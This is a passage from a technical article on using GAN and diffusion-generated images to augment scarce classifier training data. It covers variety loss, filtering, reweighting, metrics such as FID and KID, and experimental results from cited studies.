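| 1/256 of them (610) | – | 82.4 | – | 82.1 |
| 1/1024 of them (about 152) | – | 76.2 | – | 71.2 |
| DCGAN | 96.1 | 77.1 | 77.1 | 63.3 |
| WGAN | 98.2 | 83.4 | 83.5 | 65.3 |
| ALI | 93.3 | 80.1 | 82.4 | 55.8 |
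| BEGAN | 93.5 | 69.5 | 69.6 | 64.1 |
| Improved GAN | 98.4 | 70.2 | 70.1 | 61.6 |

A ResNet, a standard deep network for images, did better when trained on about 152 real photographs than on 156,160 images from any of the GANs. On a second task, telling bedrooms from kitchens, it scored 99.1% after training on real images and between 51.2% and 56.2% after training on GAN images, where guessing would score 50%.

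Wrong labels probably don't explain the result on the smiling task. The judging classifier's predictions matched 93% to 98% of the GAN labels but only 92.4% of the real ones, which suggests that the generated faces were easier to classify than real faces. The linear classifiers also fitted at least 94.5% of the GAN training images, compared with 85.7% of the real ones, so the two classes were easier to separate in the generated data. The one-dimensional example predicts this when a class is missing the samples at its edges.

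Drawing ten times as many samples changed the linear classifiers' accuracy by 0.1 points or less for four of the GANs. Accuracy improved noticeably only for ALI, by 2.3 points. *How good is my GAN?* (2018) also found that accuracy levelled off as the generated set grew.

The ResNet's scores may overstate how much variety the GANs lost. Each class came from its own GAN, and each GAN may leave distinct, faint artefacts in its images. A deep network could then learn to recognise the GAN instead of the smile, reach 100% training accuracy (as these ResNets all did) and fail on real photographs. A linear classifier is less able to do this, and judged by its scores, the loss was much smaller. WGAN's samples were worth more than 610 real images to the linear classifier, but fewer than 152 to the ResNet. Mixing real images into the training data would make this shortcut less useful, since it doesn't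 work on them.

This should give the pathologist little reassurance, because the GANs in the smiling task trained on about 156,000 photographs and hers has 200.

### Do newer generators do better?

Newer generators have narrowed the gap, mostly with the help of large datasets. Besnier, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *This dataset does not exist*, used a BigGAN pretrained on all of ImageNet. They generated 13,000 images from ten ImageNet classes and trained a ResNet on them. This ResNet scored 70.6% on real photographs, compared with 88.4% for one trained on real photographs.

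Unlike Santurkar and colleagues, they gained a lot from drawing more samples. Replacing half of the generated images after every pass through the data raised accuracy to 78.6%, and adjusting the classifier's internal normalisation with unlabelled real images raised it further to 84.2%. With ten times as many passes, the same method reached 88.8%, slightly above the real-data score. That difference is only two photographs in a test set of 500, and the classifier trained on real images wasn't given the extra passes. Still, BigGAN could evidently produce more variety than the first 13,000 samples contained. It had been trained on 1.3 million photographs of 1,000 classes, so for a ten-class problem this result mostly shows the benefit of external data.

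Wang, Schmedding and Huber (2023), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Deep Generative Data*, found a similar imbalance on CIFAR-10 with StyleGAN-XL, a much stronger GAN than those of 2018. A classifier trained on real images scored 96.3% on real images and 98.7% on StyleGAN-XL's, while classifiers trained on generated images did much worse on real ones. Most generated images gave the real-trained classifier almost no loss, meaning that it classified them correctly with high confidence. Wang and colleagues conclude that the generators omit rare combinations, such as a car in the sea. But they kept only generated images that another classifier labelled with more than 80% confidence, which must have removed some of the hard cases.

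They also found that adding these easy samples to the real data still helped slightly. They think this is because a generator can fill in variations among the common cases even if it misses the rare ones. They warn that a generator trained on a small dataset may never learn the rare cases, in which case no sampling method will produce them.

In *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains*, Zhang, Hussing and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test to the pathologist's situation, with 362 photographs of simulated injuries. StyleGAN2's images were either near-copies of training photographs or blurred averages far from any real image. *When Generative Augmentation Hurts* reports a similar loss of variety in generated images of rare pet breeds, which formed collapsed clusters.

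Zhang, Hussing and colleagues also tested several pre-trained diffusion generators. They picked about 50 good images from each and gave them to classifiers trained on real data. Recall, the share of each class that a classifier correctly identifies, was between 11% and 45% higher on these images than on comparable real photographs. Part of the difference may come from the selection, because people choosing clear, convincing images may favour easy ones. The pathologist would probably also keep easy images if she screened her samples by eye.

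### When unrealistic samples help

Even if generated samples do harm by leaving the region between classes empty, a better generator may not always help. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2017) argue in *Good Semi-supervised Learning That Requires a Bad GAN* that semi-supervised learning with a GAN needs a bad generator to work well.

Dai and colleagues study semi-supervised learning, in which a few images have labels and many more do not. The discriminator is also the classifier. It has K outputs for the real classes and one for "fake", and it is trained to label every generated image as fake. They prove that a perfect generator need not improve this classifier at all. With such a generator, the classifier does best by giving each image a one-half chance of being fake, as in an ordinary GAN, and it can do that however it divides the real images among the K classes.

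A useful generator instead fills the gaps between classes. The classifier turns an image into a vector of features f and gives class k the score w_k · f, while the fake class always scores 0. Suppose training has worked, so that some real class has a positive score at every real image and no real class has one anywhere in the gaps. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Suppose the classifier puts a typical image of class k into class j. The score for class j must be positive there.
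2. The score for class j is also positive at a labelled example of class j.
3. The score is linear in f, so it is positive everywhere on the straight line between the two.
4. That line crosses the gap between the classes, where generated samples have pushed every score to zero or below. This is a contradiction, so the classifier cannot have made the mistake.

The generated images thus force the boundary out of the dense regions and into the gaps between classes. The proof assumes that these gaps exist, that each class has at least one labelled example, and that generated samples fill the gaps.

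In their experiments, Dai and colleagues started from a GAN that only matches the average features of real images. They lowered its error from 6.83% to 4.25% on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, with 1,000 labels, and from 16.14% to 14.41% on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels. These results support the theory less directly than they seem to, because the main improvements came from making the generated samples more diverse, and they didn't use the term that pushes samples away from realistic images in either experiment. They did test that term on handwritten digits, where it reduced the number of errors from 85.0 to 79.5, well within the variation between runs.

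The pathologist can't simply copy this method, because it needs a supply of unlabelled leaves. It also never labels an in-between image "diseased". If her GAN did so at random, it would add label errors where they do the most harm.

Triple GAN, a rival approach, trains a classifier on realistic generated images with ordinary class labels. With the same small network, its error rates were 5.77% on SVHN and 16.99% on CIFAR-10, both higher than Dai and colleagues'. Li, Li and colleagues (2019) compare the two approaches at length in *Semi-supervised learning based on generative adversarial network*. *Semi-supervised Learning using Adversarial Training with Good and Bad Samples* (2019) combines them, using realistic samples as labelled data and unrealistic ones to keep the decision boundary in the gaps between classes.

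Labeled samples near a boundary can also help, if the labels are correct. *ScoreMix* (2025) uses a diffusion model to blend two identities and reports better recognition after training on the blended images. These images lie close to both sources but form compact groups of their own, which suggests that ambiguity, rather than poor image quality, makes them hard to classify.

### Training the generator for the classifier

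An ordinary GAN is not trained to make images that help a classifier. One remedy is to train the GAN and the classifier together, as DADA does (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2018). The discriminator is again the classifier, but it has 2k outputs for k classes, one for real and one for generated images of each class. For the leaves, these would be "real healthy", "real diseased", "generated healthy" and "generated diseased". At test time, DADA adds the two "diseased" probabilities together and does the same for "healthy".

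The classifier has to separate generated diseased leaves from generated healthy ones, using the same features it uses for real leaves. It doesn't have to treat the generated leaves as real, which may reduce the effect of the generator's errors. The method needs no unlabelled images. Some generated samples look unnatural, and Zhang, Liu and colleagues suggest that these help to mark the decision boundary.

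DADA helped most when data were very scarce. On SVHN, its accuracy compared with training on the real images alone was:

| Real images per class | Real images only | DADA |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 37.7% | 49.7% |
| 100 | 68.7% | 75.8% |
| 200 | 82.7% | 84.7% |
| 500 | 89.7% | 89.3% |

This comparison did not include ordinary augmentation, because flipping or shifting the digits could do harm. On CIFAR-10, DADA alone beat ordinary augmentation only below about 300 images per class. Combining the two worked best at every size from 50 to 1,000 images per class. A plain GAN trained separately on each class was barely better than no augmentation, so DADA's joint training seems to matter.

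The gains on practical datasets were smaller. With 350 training photographs of facial expressions, DADA raised the accuracy of a network pre-trained on ImageNet from 82.86% to 85.71%, a difference of four photographs in a test set of 140. On recordings of brain activity, for which no standard augmentation existed, DADA raised average accuracy from 77.6% to 79.3%. On mammograms, DADA alone scored 61.96%, slightly below an earlier method that learns how to combine ordinary transformations. When combined with ordinary augmentation, DADA scored 65.49%, higher than the earlier method.

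Besnier and colleagues kept the generator fixed and searched for useful inputs to it. They generate an image from a random noise vector z, then adjust z in small steps to lower the score of whichever class the classifier currently ranks highest. They keep the length of z fixed so that the image stays plausible. This moves the image towards the classifier's decision boundary. The method raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.2 points, depending on what else they did. However, an image may be hard to classify because its label is wrong, and a generator trained on images of 200 leaves would be much more likely than BigGAN to produce mislabelled images.

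### Filtering

A simpler remedy is to discard bad samples. A classifier can reject generated images whose predicted class differs from the requested one, or a rule can filter images by comparing their features with those of real images.

The results are mixed. When Noriega Cedeño added one filtered, generated brain scan per real scan, one classifier's accuracy rose by 1.02 points, but a random forest did not benefit. Zhang, Hussing and colleagues added hand-picked generated images to the injury photographs and applied ordinary augmentation to the whole set. Their results ranged from about 24% better to 16% worse than with ordinary augmentation alone, depending on the generator and the type of injury.

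A filter trained on the same scarce data can spoil the output of even a perfect generator. For the same two true distributions as before, a classifier trained on a few leaves might put its boundary at 0.5 instead of 0. Used as a filter, it would reject the 6.7% of generated healthy leaves above 0.5 and the 30.9% of diseased leaves below it, even though all of them were labelled correctly. The remaining leaves separate perfectly at 0.5, so a new classifier trained on them would learn the same wrong boundary, with no training errors to indicate a problem. Its error on real leaves would be 18.8%. Without the filter, the perfect generator's samples would have moved the boundary back to 0.

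The classifier that relied on cloudy backgrounds would cause similar damage by rejecting accurate generated images of diseased leaves in sunshine. The remaining images would link grey skies to disease even more strongly than the photographs did.

Filtering for high confidence causes another problem. In the example, a filter that knew the true distributions and required 80% confidence would discard every sample between about −0.69 and 0.69. These are the third of the samples that show where the boundary should go. The remaining samples resemble the output of a generator with boundary distortion.

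A filter can correct the classifier's errors only if it uses information the classifier lacks. Nguyen, Nguyen-Tri and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Improving Generalization of Few-Shot Models with Synthetic Data*, describe two methods that reject images misclassified by CLIP, a network pre-trained on a huge collection of captioned images. An expert checking the leaf images could also supply such outside information. Nguyen and colleagues' analysis favours samples that are both diverse and close to real ones, but a filter can only reduce diversity.

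### Reweighting

Instead of discarding samples, one can give each a weight in the classifier's loss. The ideal weight for a generated image x is

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_g(x)}$$

which makes kinds of image that the generator produces too rarely count for more. The discriminator offers a way to estimate it, because for the best discriminator this ratio equals D(x) / (1 − D(x)).

In the example with the shrunken diseased class, the ideal weight is 0.5 for a generated leaf at the class mean of 1, about 2.2 for one at 0, and about 200 for one at −1. Although 2.3% of real diseased leaves lie at or below −1, 500 draws from the generator would probably include none in that range. If one did appear, it would dominate the training set. The weights have infinite variance in this example, so estimates that rely on them can be very unstable.

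Missing modes are a worse problem because they have no samples to reweight. Odunlami and colleagues point out that reweighting is well defined only if the generated distribution covers the real one. They add that GANs probably fail to do so because they map a low-dimensional noise vector into a much larger space of images. When data is scarce, the weights are also suspect, because an overfitted discriminator would give almost no weight to even a convincing new leaf image.

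Reweighting has also worked with more data and with diffusion models. Kua and Song cite a 2025 study in which An and colleagues first trained diffusion models to match the real data more closely, then raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by reweighting the generated samples.

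## How is the quality of generated samples measured, and does it predict their usefulness?

Training a classifier with generated leaf images directly tests whether they help it. Researchers usually judge a generator first by a score that takes less computation, most often the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). Such scores can reveal a very bad generator, but they are poor predictors of which of several decent ones will improve a classifier.

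### Inception score

Inception is a network that sorts photographs into ImageNet's classes. The Inception score of a generator with distribution p_g is

$$\text{IS} = \exp\big(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_g}\,\text{KL}(p(y|x)\,\|\,p(y))\big)$$

Here p(y|x) is the class probabilities that Inception gives for the generated image x, and p(y) is their average over all generated images. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far p(y|x) is from p(y). The score is high when Inception assigns each image to one class with high probability and the images together cover many classes. If the images are spread equally over ten classes and each is assigned to its class with probability 1, the score is 10.

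The Inception Score doesn't compare generated images with real ones, and it ignores variety within a class. A generator that produced only one sharp image per class would get the maximum score. A high score also doesn't show whether a generator keeps healthy and diseased leaves distinct, because neither is an ImageNet class.

### Fréchet Inception distance

FID does use real images. It takes 2,048 features of each image from a late layer of Inception, then fits one Gaussian to the real images' features and another to the generated images' features:

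$$\text{FID} = \|m_r-m_g\|^2 + \text{Tr}\big(C_r+C_g-2(C_rC_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

The vectors m are the two means, the matrices C are the two covariances, and Tr adds up a matrix's diagonal. With a single feature, the formula reduces to

$$(m_r-m_g)^2+(s_r-s_g)^2$$

where s is a standard deviation. Take real data with distribution N(0, 1). Samples with the right mean but a standard deviation of 0.5 score (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25. Samples with the right spread but a mean of 0.5 also score 0.25.

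These two faults can affect a classifier very differently. In the earlier example, brownness follows N(−1, 1) for healthy leaves and N(1, 1) for diseased ones. The table covers generators that learn the healthy class perfectly but the diseased class with various faults. It shows the errors that the best rule for each generator's data makes on real leaves.

| Generated diseased leaves | FID of diseased class | Healthy leaves misclassified | Diseased leaves missed |
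|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Standard deviation 0.5 | 0.25 | 12.1% | 21.9% |
| Mean 1.5 | 0.25 | 10.6% | 22.7% |
| Mean 0.5 | 0.25 | 22.7% | 10.6% |

Two generators with the same Fréchet inception distance (FID) can have opposite effects on a classifier. One that makes diseased leaves too brown causes the classifier to miss more disease, while one that makes them too pale causes it to miss less.

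FID also depends only on the means and covariances of the features. For example, a generator that produces only the values −1 and 1, equally often, has an FID of zero against N(0, 1), because both distributions have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Two images could not match the covariances of 2,048 features, but a generator can still match both statistics while producing individual images that are wrong.

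### Kernel Inception distance

KID drops the Gaussian assumption and compares images in pairs:

$$\text{KID} = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]+\mathbb{E}[k(g,g')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,g)], \qquad k(a,b)=\Big(\frac{a\cdot b}{d}+1\Big)^3$$

Here x and x′ are the features of two real images, g and g′ are the features of two generated images, and d is the number of features. The first two terms are the average similarity within each set, and the last is the average similarity between the sets.

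With one feature, multiplying out the cube shows that KID is three times the squared difference in means, plus three times the squared difference in mean squares, plus the squared difference in mean cubes. The narrow and shifted samples, which had equal FIDs, now have different KIDs of 1.69 and 3.58, but neither value alone is enough to identify the fault. The generator that produces only −1 and 1 also has a KID of zero, because its mean, mean square and mean cube match those of N(0, 1).

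### When there are few images

Even a perfect generator has a positive FID in practice, because the mean and covariance of a finite sample always differ slightly from the true values. If FID used only one feature, with variance 1, a perfect generator's score would average about 3/n for n real and n generated images, or 0.03 for 100 of each. The actual FID accumulates such errors over 2,048 features and all the correlations between them.

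*How good is my GAN?* shows how much the number of images can affect FID, using real photographs, which should score close to zero against each other. Real CIFAR-10 images had an FID of 2.1 with the standard code and 9.4 with 5,000 images in each set, although the second calculation also estimated the covariance differently. An FID is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many images were used, and two FIDs are comparable only if that number is the same.

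The pathologist has far fewer than 5,000 images. A covariance matrix fitted to 100 diseased leaves describes variation in at most 99 of the 2,048 directions. Kumarasinghe, Bui and Ghanbarzadeh (2026), in *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training*, put the minimum at roughly 2,048 real and 2,048 generated images. Only one of the seven classes in their skin-lesion collection was that large, and the others had between 92 and 890 training images, so they computed FID on all classes pooled. The pooled score ignores labels, so a generator that swapped "healthy" and "diseased" on every image would get the same FID.

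KID avoids the bias because its estimate leaves out each image's similarity to itself, which makes it right on average. A single estimate can still be far off. In *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, Ravuri and Vinyals (2019) judged KID too variable to trust with about 1,000 images per class, ten times as many as the pathologist has.

### Features learned from ImageNet

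All these scores depend on what Inception learned from everyday photographs. *GAN-Based Data Augmentation and Anonymization for Skin-Lesion Analysis* (Bissoto et al., 2021) calls FID and the Inception score "questionable" for medical images for this reason. The same concern applies to fine-grained classes. A faint early spot decides a leaf's label but may barely change features learned to distinguish a dog from a bus.

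The opposite error also occurs, where the features are sensitive to changes that hardly matter. Ravuri and Vinyals passed ImageNet's photographs through VQ-VAE-2, a generator that compresses and rebuilds images. The rebuilt photographs looked almost the same as the originals, and a classifier trained on them was 69.9% accurate, against 73.1% for one trained on the originals. The rebuilt photographs had an FID of 8.69. BigGAN-deep, a later version of BigGAN, had a better FID of 7.42 at one setting, but a classifier trained on its images was 39.1% accurate.

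The evidence so far doesn't show that replacing ImageNet features makes FID more reliable, though the objection to them is plausible. Kumarasinghe and colleagues used FID to choose among 16 settings of a diffusion model, computing it once with Inception and once with DINOv2, a newer and more general network. The setting chosen with Inception produced better training images for one classifier than the setting chosen with DINOv2, and there was no clear difference for another classifier. Because this compares only two settings, it is weak evidence about the networks in general. The same paper cites Woodland and colleagues, who found that ImageNet features agreed with medical experts' rankings of generators more consistently than features learned from medical images did.

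### Precision, recall, density and coverage

Precision and recall score realism and variety separately. Around each real image, draw a ball in feature space that just reaches its k-th nearest real neighbour, and call it B(x). Do the same around each generated image, using its generated neighbours, and call it B(g). With N real images x_i and M generated images g_j,

$$\text{precision}=\frac{1}{M}\,\#\{j: g_j \text{ lies in some } B(x_i)\}, \qquad \text{recall}=\frac{1}{N}\,\#\{i: x_i \text{ lies in some } B(g_j)\}$$

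where # counts the members of a set. Precision falls when generated images are unlike any real one, and recall falls when the generator leaves out kinds of real image.

Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, showed that outliers distort both measures and that the measures can fail to recognise two identical distributions. They proposed two replacements that use only the balls around real images:

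$$\text{density}=\frac{1}{kM}\sum_{j}\#\{i: g_j\in B(x_i)\}, \qquad \text{coverage}=\frac{1}{N}\,\#\{i: B(x_i)\text{ contains some } g_j\}$$

A small example shows why this helps. Suppose the real leaves have brownness 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, and k = 2. The second-nearest neighbour of the outlier at 10 is at 2, so the outlier's ball runs from 2 to 18. Three generated leaves at 5.5, 6 and 6.5 resemble no real leaf, but they all fall inside that ball, so precision is 100%. Density is only 0.5, because each generated leaf lies in one ball instead of the two needed for a density of 1. Coverage is 20%, because four of the five real leaves have no generated leaf in their balls.

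Recall is 0 at this point. Adding a single absurd sample at −10 raises it to 80%, because the sample's second-nearest neighbour is at 6, so its ball contains four of the five real leaves. Coverage stays at 20%.

Density and coverage also miss some problems. A generator that copies its training set gets full coverage of that set, and neither measure checks labels unless computed separately for each class. *Position* (2025) tested fidelity and diversity measures with simple sanity checks, and every measure failed many of them.

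### Letting a classifier judge

Shmelkov, Schmid and Alahari proposed two measures that test generated images on the classification task itself. GAN-train trains a classifier on generated images and measures its accuracy on real ones. GAN-test does the reverse. The GAN-train score is low if the generated images lack variety, look wrong or have the wrong labels. GAN-test mostly reflects whether the images are recognisable, so a generator that repeated one good picture per class would score very well.

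On CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 classes, two GANs called SNGAN and WGAN-GP both had an FID of 15.6. SNGAN scored 45.0% on GAN-train and 59.4% on GAN-test, while WGAN-GP scored 26.7% and 40.4%. A classifier trained on real images scored 69.4%. Five volunteers who compared pairs of images couldn't see the difference between the GANs either, and picked SNGAN's image as more realistic in 230 of 500 trials.

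GAN-train and GAN-test can also separate faults that FID combines into one score. When Shmelkov and colleagues added slight noise to CIFAR-10's training images, the FID between the originals and the noisy copies was 27.1. When they also cut the set to 5,000 images, FID rose only to 29.6. GAN-test stayed at 95%, but GAN-train fell from 91% to 80%, correctly reflecting the loss of variety.

The Classification Accuracy Score of Ravuri and Vinyals is the GAN-train measure applied to ImageNet. They replaced every training photograph with a BigGAN-deep image of the same class. Accuracy on real photographs fell from 73.1% to 42.7%, and top-5 accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if the true class is among the five most likely, fell from 91.5% to 65.9%. Accuracy was zero for four classes, including balloons and spatulas. VQ-VAE-2 had a far worse FID than BigGAN-deep (38.05 against 11.78),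 but a classifier trained on its images was more accurate, at 54.8%.

They also varied BigGAN-deep's truncation, a limit on how far the noise values can be from zero. A low limit produces clearer but more similar images.

| Truncation | Inception score | FID | Accuracy on real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 339 | 20.75 | 5.1% |
| 0.50 | 316 | 14.37 | 15.7% |
| 1.00 | 215 | 7.42 | 39.1% |
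| 1.50 | 109 | 11.78 | 42.7% |
| 2.00 | 50 | 28.67 | 41.0% |
| Real photographs | 332 | 2.47 | 73.1% |

The Inception score is best at 0.20, where it is better than the score for real photographs, but the images are nearly useless as a training set. FID is best at 1.00, and accuracy is best at 1.50.

GAN-test is easier to run because it needs only a classifier trained on real images. *Synthetic Melanoma Image Generation and Evaluation Using Generative Adversarial Networks* (2026) reports that an existing skin-lesion classifier recognised 83% of 1,000 StyleGAN2 melanomas, and calls such recognition necessary but not sufficient for the images to be useful. "Necessary" seems too strong to me for individual images, because the classifier could learn most from correctly labelled melanomas that it gets wrong.

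### Training on samples alone is a different test

GAN-train replaces the real images with generated ones, so the classifier has to learn everything from the generated images. Augmentation keeps the real images, so the generated ones only need to add something new without doing much harm to the classifier.

A GAN that only copied the pathologist's photographs would score as well on GAN-train as the photographs themselves, but add nothing to them. Samples can also score badly and still be useful. A generator that made only faintly spotted diseased leaves and blemished healthy ones, all correctly labelled, would do badly on GAN-train because it produces no ordinary leaves. But the pathologist's real photographs already contain plenty of those, so these samples might be exactly what she needs.

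Simionescu and Costa (2026), in *Beyond Realism*, measure the two things separately. Their "Quality" is the GAN-train score divided by the score from real training data. Their "Utility" is

$$U=\frac{a_{\text{real+generated}}-a_{\text{real}}}{a_{\text{real+more real}}-a_{\text{real}}}$$

where each a is a classifier's score on real test data, and the generated and extra real sets are the same size. A Utility of 0.3 means that the generated images gave 30% of the benefit of collecting as many real ones. They cut values below 0 to 0, so a Utility of 0 can conceal actual harm.

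One experiment gradually replaced good samples with copies of training examples. Utility fell while the samples' measured similarity to the real data rose. Another experiment compared two simple ways of making new points from old ones. SMOTE places a point between two neighbours of the same class. The alternative adds the difference between two neighbours to a third point, so it can reach beyond the existing data. On a task with two interlocking spirals, both had a perfect Quality of 1.000, but Utility was 0.41 for SMOTE and 0.73 for the alternative.

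### Does any measure predict the gain?

Ravuri and Vinyals tested whether quality scores predict usefulness by adding BigGAN-deep images to the full ImageNet training set. Only images from some of the lowest truncation settings helped, raising top-5 accuracy by about 0.2 points, even though those settings gave the worst accuracy when classifiers were trained on generated images alone. All the other generated images they tried, including VQ-VAE-2's, lowered accuracy. They conclude that the Inception score, FID and their own score all fail to predict the gain. This is probably because the real photographs already supplied variety, so clean images did less harm than varied but flawed ones.

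Simionescu and Costa give a more recent comparison on CIFAR-10. They trained each generator on half of the training set and kept the other half as the extra real data. The classifier was an ensemble of decision trees, which is much weaker on images than a deep network. The table includes their three GANs and three diffusion models.

| Generator | FID | Recall | Quality | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
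| DDPM (diffusion) | 6.67 | 0.122 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| UNet-CFG (diffusion) | 9.62 | 0.093 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| StyleGAN2-lite (GAN) | 19.26 | 0.002 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Transformer2D (diffusion) | 20.13 | 0.065 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| DCGAN (GAN) | 21.62 | 0.078 | 0.67 | 0 |
| WGAN-GP (GAN) | 42.62 | 0.017 | 0.72 | 0 |

Three of these generators have FIDs of about 20, but one is the most useful of all and the other two are useless. Recall would have flagged StyleGAN2-lite but not DCGAN. Quality predicts usefulness best here, since the three useful generators have the three highest values. This did not hold on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, where StyleGAN2-lite ranked eighth of nine on FID and seventh on Quality but tied for the highest Utility, 0.09, with a GAN that ranked first on FID.

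*Discriminative Span as a Predictor of Synthetic Data Utility via Classifier Reconstruction* (2026) reports a seemingly impressive result for classifier-based scores. The accuracy of a linear classifier on pre-trained features correlated at 0.99 to 1.00 with the best result that three deep networks achieved. The correlation for Fréchet distance was 0.52, which has the wrong sign because a lower distance is supposed to be better. However, the generated images in this experiment replaced the real positive class. The result shows that a quick GAN-train test can substitute for a slow one, but not whether either test predicts the benefit of adding generated images to real ones.

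Images with a better (lower) FID can even be worse training data. In *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) repainted some of a diffusion model's images in the style of random paintings, which also brings in external data. For CIFAR-100, FID was 3.32 without repainting. Accuracy was highest when they repainted 40% of the generated images, which gave an FID of 9.55. Accuracy on corrupted images, such as blurred or noisy ones, was highest at 50%, with an FID of 13.06. Repainting raises FID because it destroys realistic texture, but it may also stop the classifier from relying on texture that the generator got wrong.

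FID predicts usefulness better when the differences in quality are large. Kua and Song's weakest generator on CIFAR-10 had an FID of 113.9, compared with 11.0 or less for the other three, and it helped the least. On MNIST, though, the generator with the worst FID was not the least helpful. *Efficacy of Image Similarity as a Metric* (2025) found that generated sets with lower FID gave larger gains on a small set of retinal images, but the task was to outline structures in the images, not to classify them.

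Kumarasinghe and colleagues ran the broadest test. They generated 275,472 skin-lesion images with a diffusion model at early and late stages of its training, then used each of 16 measures to select 8,012 of them. Classifiers trained only on the images selected by FID scored 0.511, against 0.475 for random selection, on a scale where 1 is perfect and missed cases are penalized more than false alarms. Of the 12 measures that rate single images, 11 did worse than random selection, though each had only one run. FID's advantage was large for vascular lesions (0.680 against 0.548) but absent for dermatofibroma, the rarest class (0.137 against 0.156).

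Training on real images alone gave a score of 0.515 on a separate test set. Adding randomly chosen generated images raised the score to 0.556, and adding images chosen by FID instead raised it to 0.570. Choosing by FID therefore helped, but random choice gave about three quarters of the same improvement.

Kua and Song propose a measure closer to the classifier's own view. Take a set of classifiers f, and for each one compare its error rate on real test images with its error rate on generated images:

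$$\hat L(G)=\max_f\,\big|\text{err}_{\text{real}}(f)-\text{err}_{G}(f)\big|$$

A large gap means that at least one classifier performs much better or much worse on the generated images than on real ones. Generators with a larger gap tended to help less on five of six datasets, but none of these generators was a GAN. The measure also doesn't save the pathologist any work, because the set of classifiers included those already trained on the generated images, so she would know whether the images had helped by the time she could compute it.

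There is even less evidence for GANs trained on scarce data. *How good is my GAN?* found that SNGAN, its best GAN by GAN-train, lowered classifier accuracy when trained on a few thousand images and used for augmentation. *Does DCGAN-Based Synthetic Augmentation Improve Brain Tumor MRI Classification?* (2026) reports high FIDs and no change in accuracy. This is consistent with FID detecting bad generators, but results from a single generator can't show that a better FID would have improved accuracy. I would use FID or inspect the samples to discard obvious failures, then train the classifier with and without the remaining synthetic data.

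### Which images to test on

That comparison is reliable only if the test set consists of real images that were not used to make or choose the generated ones. If the pathologist trains her GAN on all her photographs and sets some aside for testing afterwards, the GAN can generate near-copies of the test leaves, with their labels attached. Training the classifier on these copies inflates its test accuracy, even though it never trains on the test photographs directly.

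Siedel and colleagues tuned their method on a fifth of the training data, but the diffusion model that generated their images had been trained on all of it. This inflated validation accuracy and led them to overestimate the best share of generated images. They recommend keeping validation data separate from the generator's training data.

Using test results to choose between models also leaks information. If the pathologist tries 20 snapshots of her GAN and reports the best test result, that result is partly luck. With 100 test leaves and a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 4 points. If the 20 results were independent, the best of them would average about 87% even if every snapshot were equally good. Results on the same test leaves are correlated, so the real inflation would be smaller, but not zero. Keeping only generated leaves that resemble the test photographs, or tuning the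 mixing ratio on those photographs, causes the same problem. Kumarasinghe and colleagues made all such choices on 2,003 validation images and used the 1,512 test images only for the final comparison.

Photographs of the same plant should also stay on the same side of the split. The skin-lesion collection contains many lesions photographed more than once, and two pictures of the same lesion are nearly duplicates.

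With only a few hundred real images, setting some aside for testing hurts training. Testing on generated images instead is risky, because a classifier can do very well on a GAN's narrow range of leaves and still miss many real ones, as in the earlier example. Hoang Thanh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) show in *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error* that generated data can improve an estimate of test error, but their method still needs some real labelled examples, and its accuracy depends on how closely the generator matches the real distribution. They tested it on simulated and tabular data, not photographs. Cross-validation is the safer way to save images. The pathologist splits the photographs into five parts and tests on each in turn, but each time she has to retrain the GAN and any filter without the part she will test on.

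## Do GAN samples raise test accuracy when real images are few?

GAN samples can raise test accuracy, but most of the largest gains came from GANs trained on more data than the classifier was, or from comparisons with a weak baseline. GANs trained only on the scarce images have lowered accuracy in some experiments and raised it in others. Where they raised it, well-chosen ordinary augmentation often raised it about as much.

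### Retraining the GAN on each small set

The most direct early test comes from *How good is my GAN?* (2018). Shmelkov and colleagues cut CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 to 2,500, 5,000 or 10,000 images and retrained SNGAN on each reduced set. They generated as many images as each set contained, and compared a classifier trained on only the real images with one trained on the real and generated images together. The table gives accuracy on real test images.

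| Real images | CIFAR-10, real only | CIFAR-10, real + GAN | CIFAR-100, real only | CIFAR-100, real + GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 73.4% | 67.0% | 25.6% | 23.9% |
| 5,000 | 80.9% | 77.9% | 40.0% | 33.5% |
| 10,000 | 85.8% | 83.5% | 51.5% | 45.5% |

Adding generated images lowered accuracy in all six cases. Shmelkov and colleagues call the drop slight, but on CIFAR-10 at the smallest size it nearly matched the gain from adding real data. Adding 2,500 real images to the first 2,500 raised accuracy by 7.5 points, while adding 2,500 generated ones lowered it by 6.4. The table has one figure per setting and no measure of spread, so the smallest drop (1.7 points) could be noise, but noise probably doesn't explain a drop in all six cases.

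On CIFAR-10, adding GAN samples lowered test accuracy less when the GAN had more training data. This trend did not appear on CIFAR-100, perhaps because a classifier trained on 25 images per class was right only a quarter of the time and had little accuracy to lose. SNGAN also predates the methods that stop a discriminator from memorising a small dataset, so a more recent GAN may do less harm.

In another experiment, Shmelkov and colleagues trained SNGAN on all 50,000 images and added 50,000 generated images to 2,500 real ones. This time the generated images helped, and the classifier did better than one trained on 5,000 real images. They helped because they carried some of the information in the 47,500 real images that the classifier never received. On CIFAR-10, a classifier trained only on this GAN's images scored 82.2%, compared with 80.9% for one trained on 5,000 real images. When all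 the real images are available, training on them directly works better, and it gave 92.8%. Adding generated images to all 50,000 real ones brought no noticeable gain on CIFAR-10 and slightly lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100.

### Learning variation from other classes

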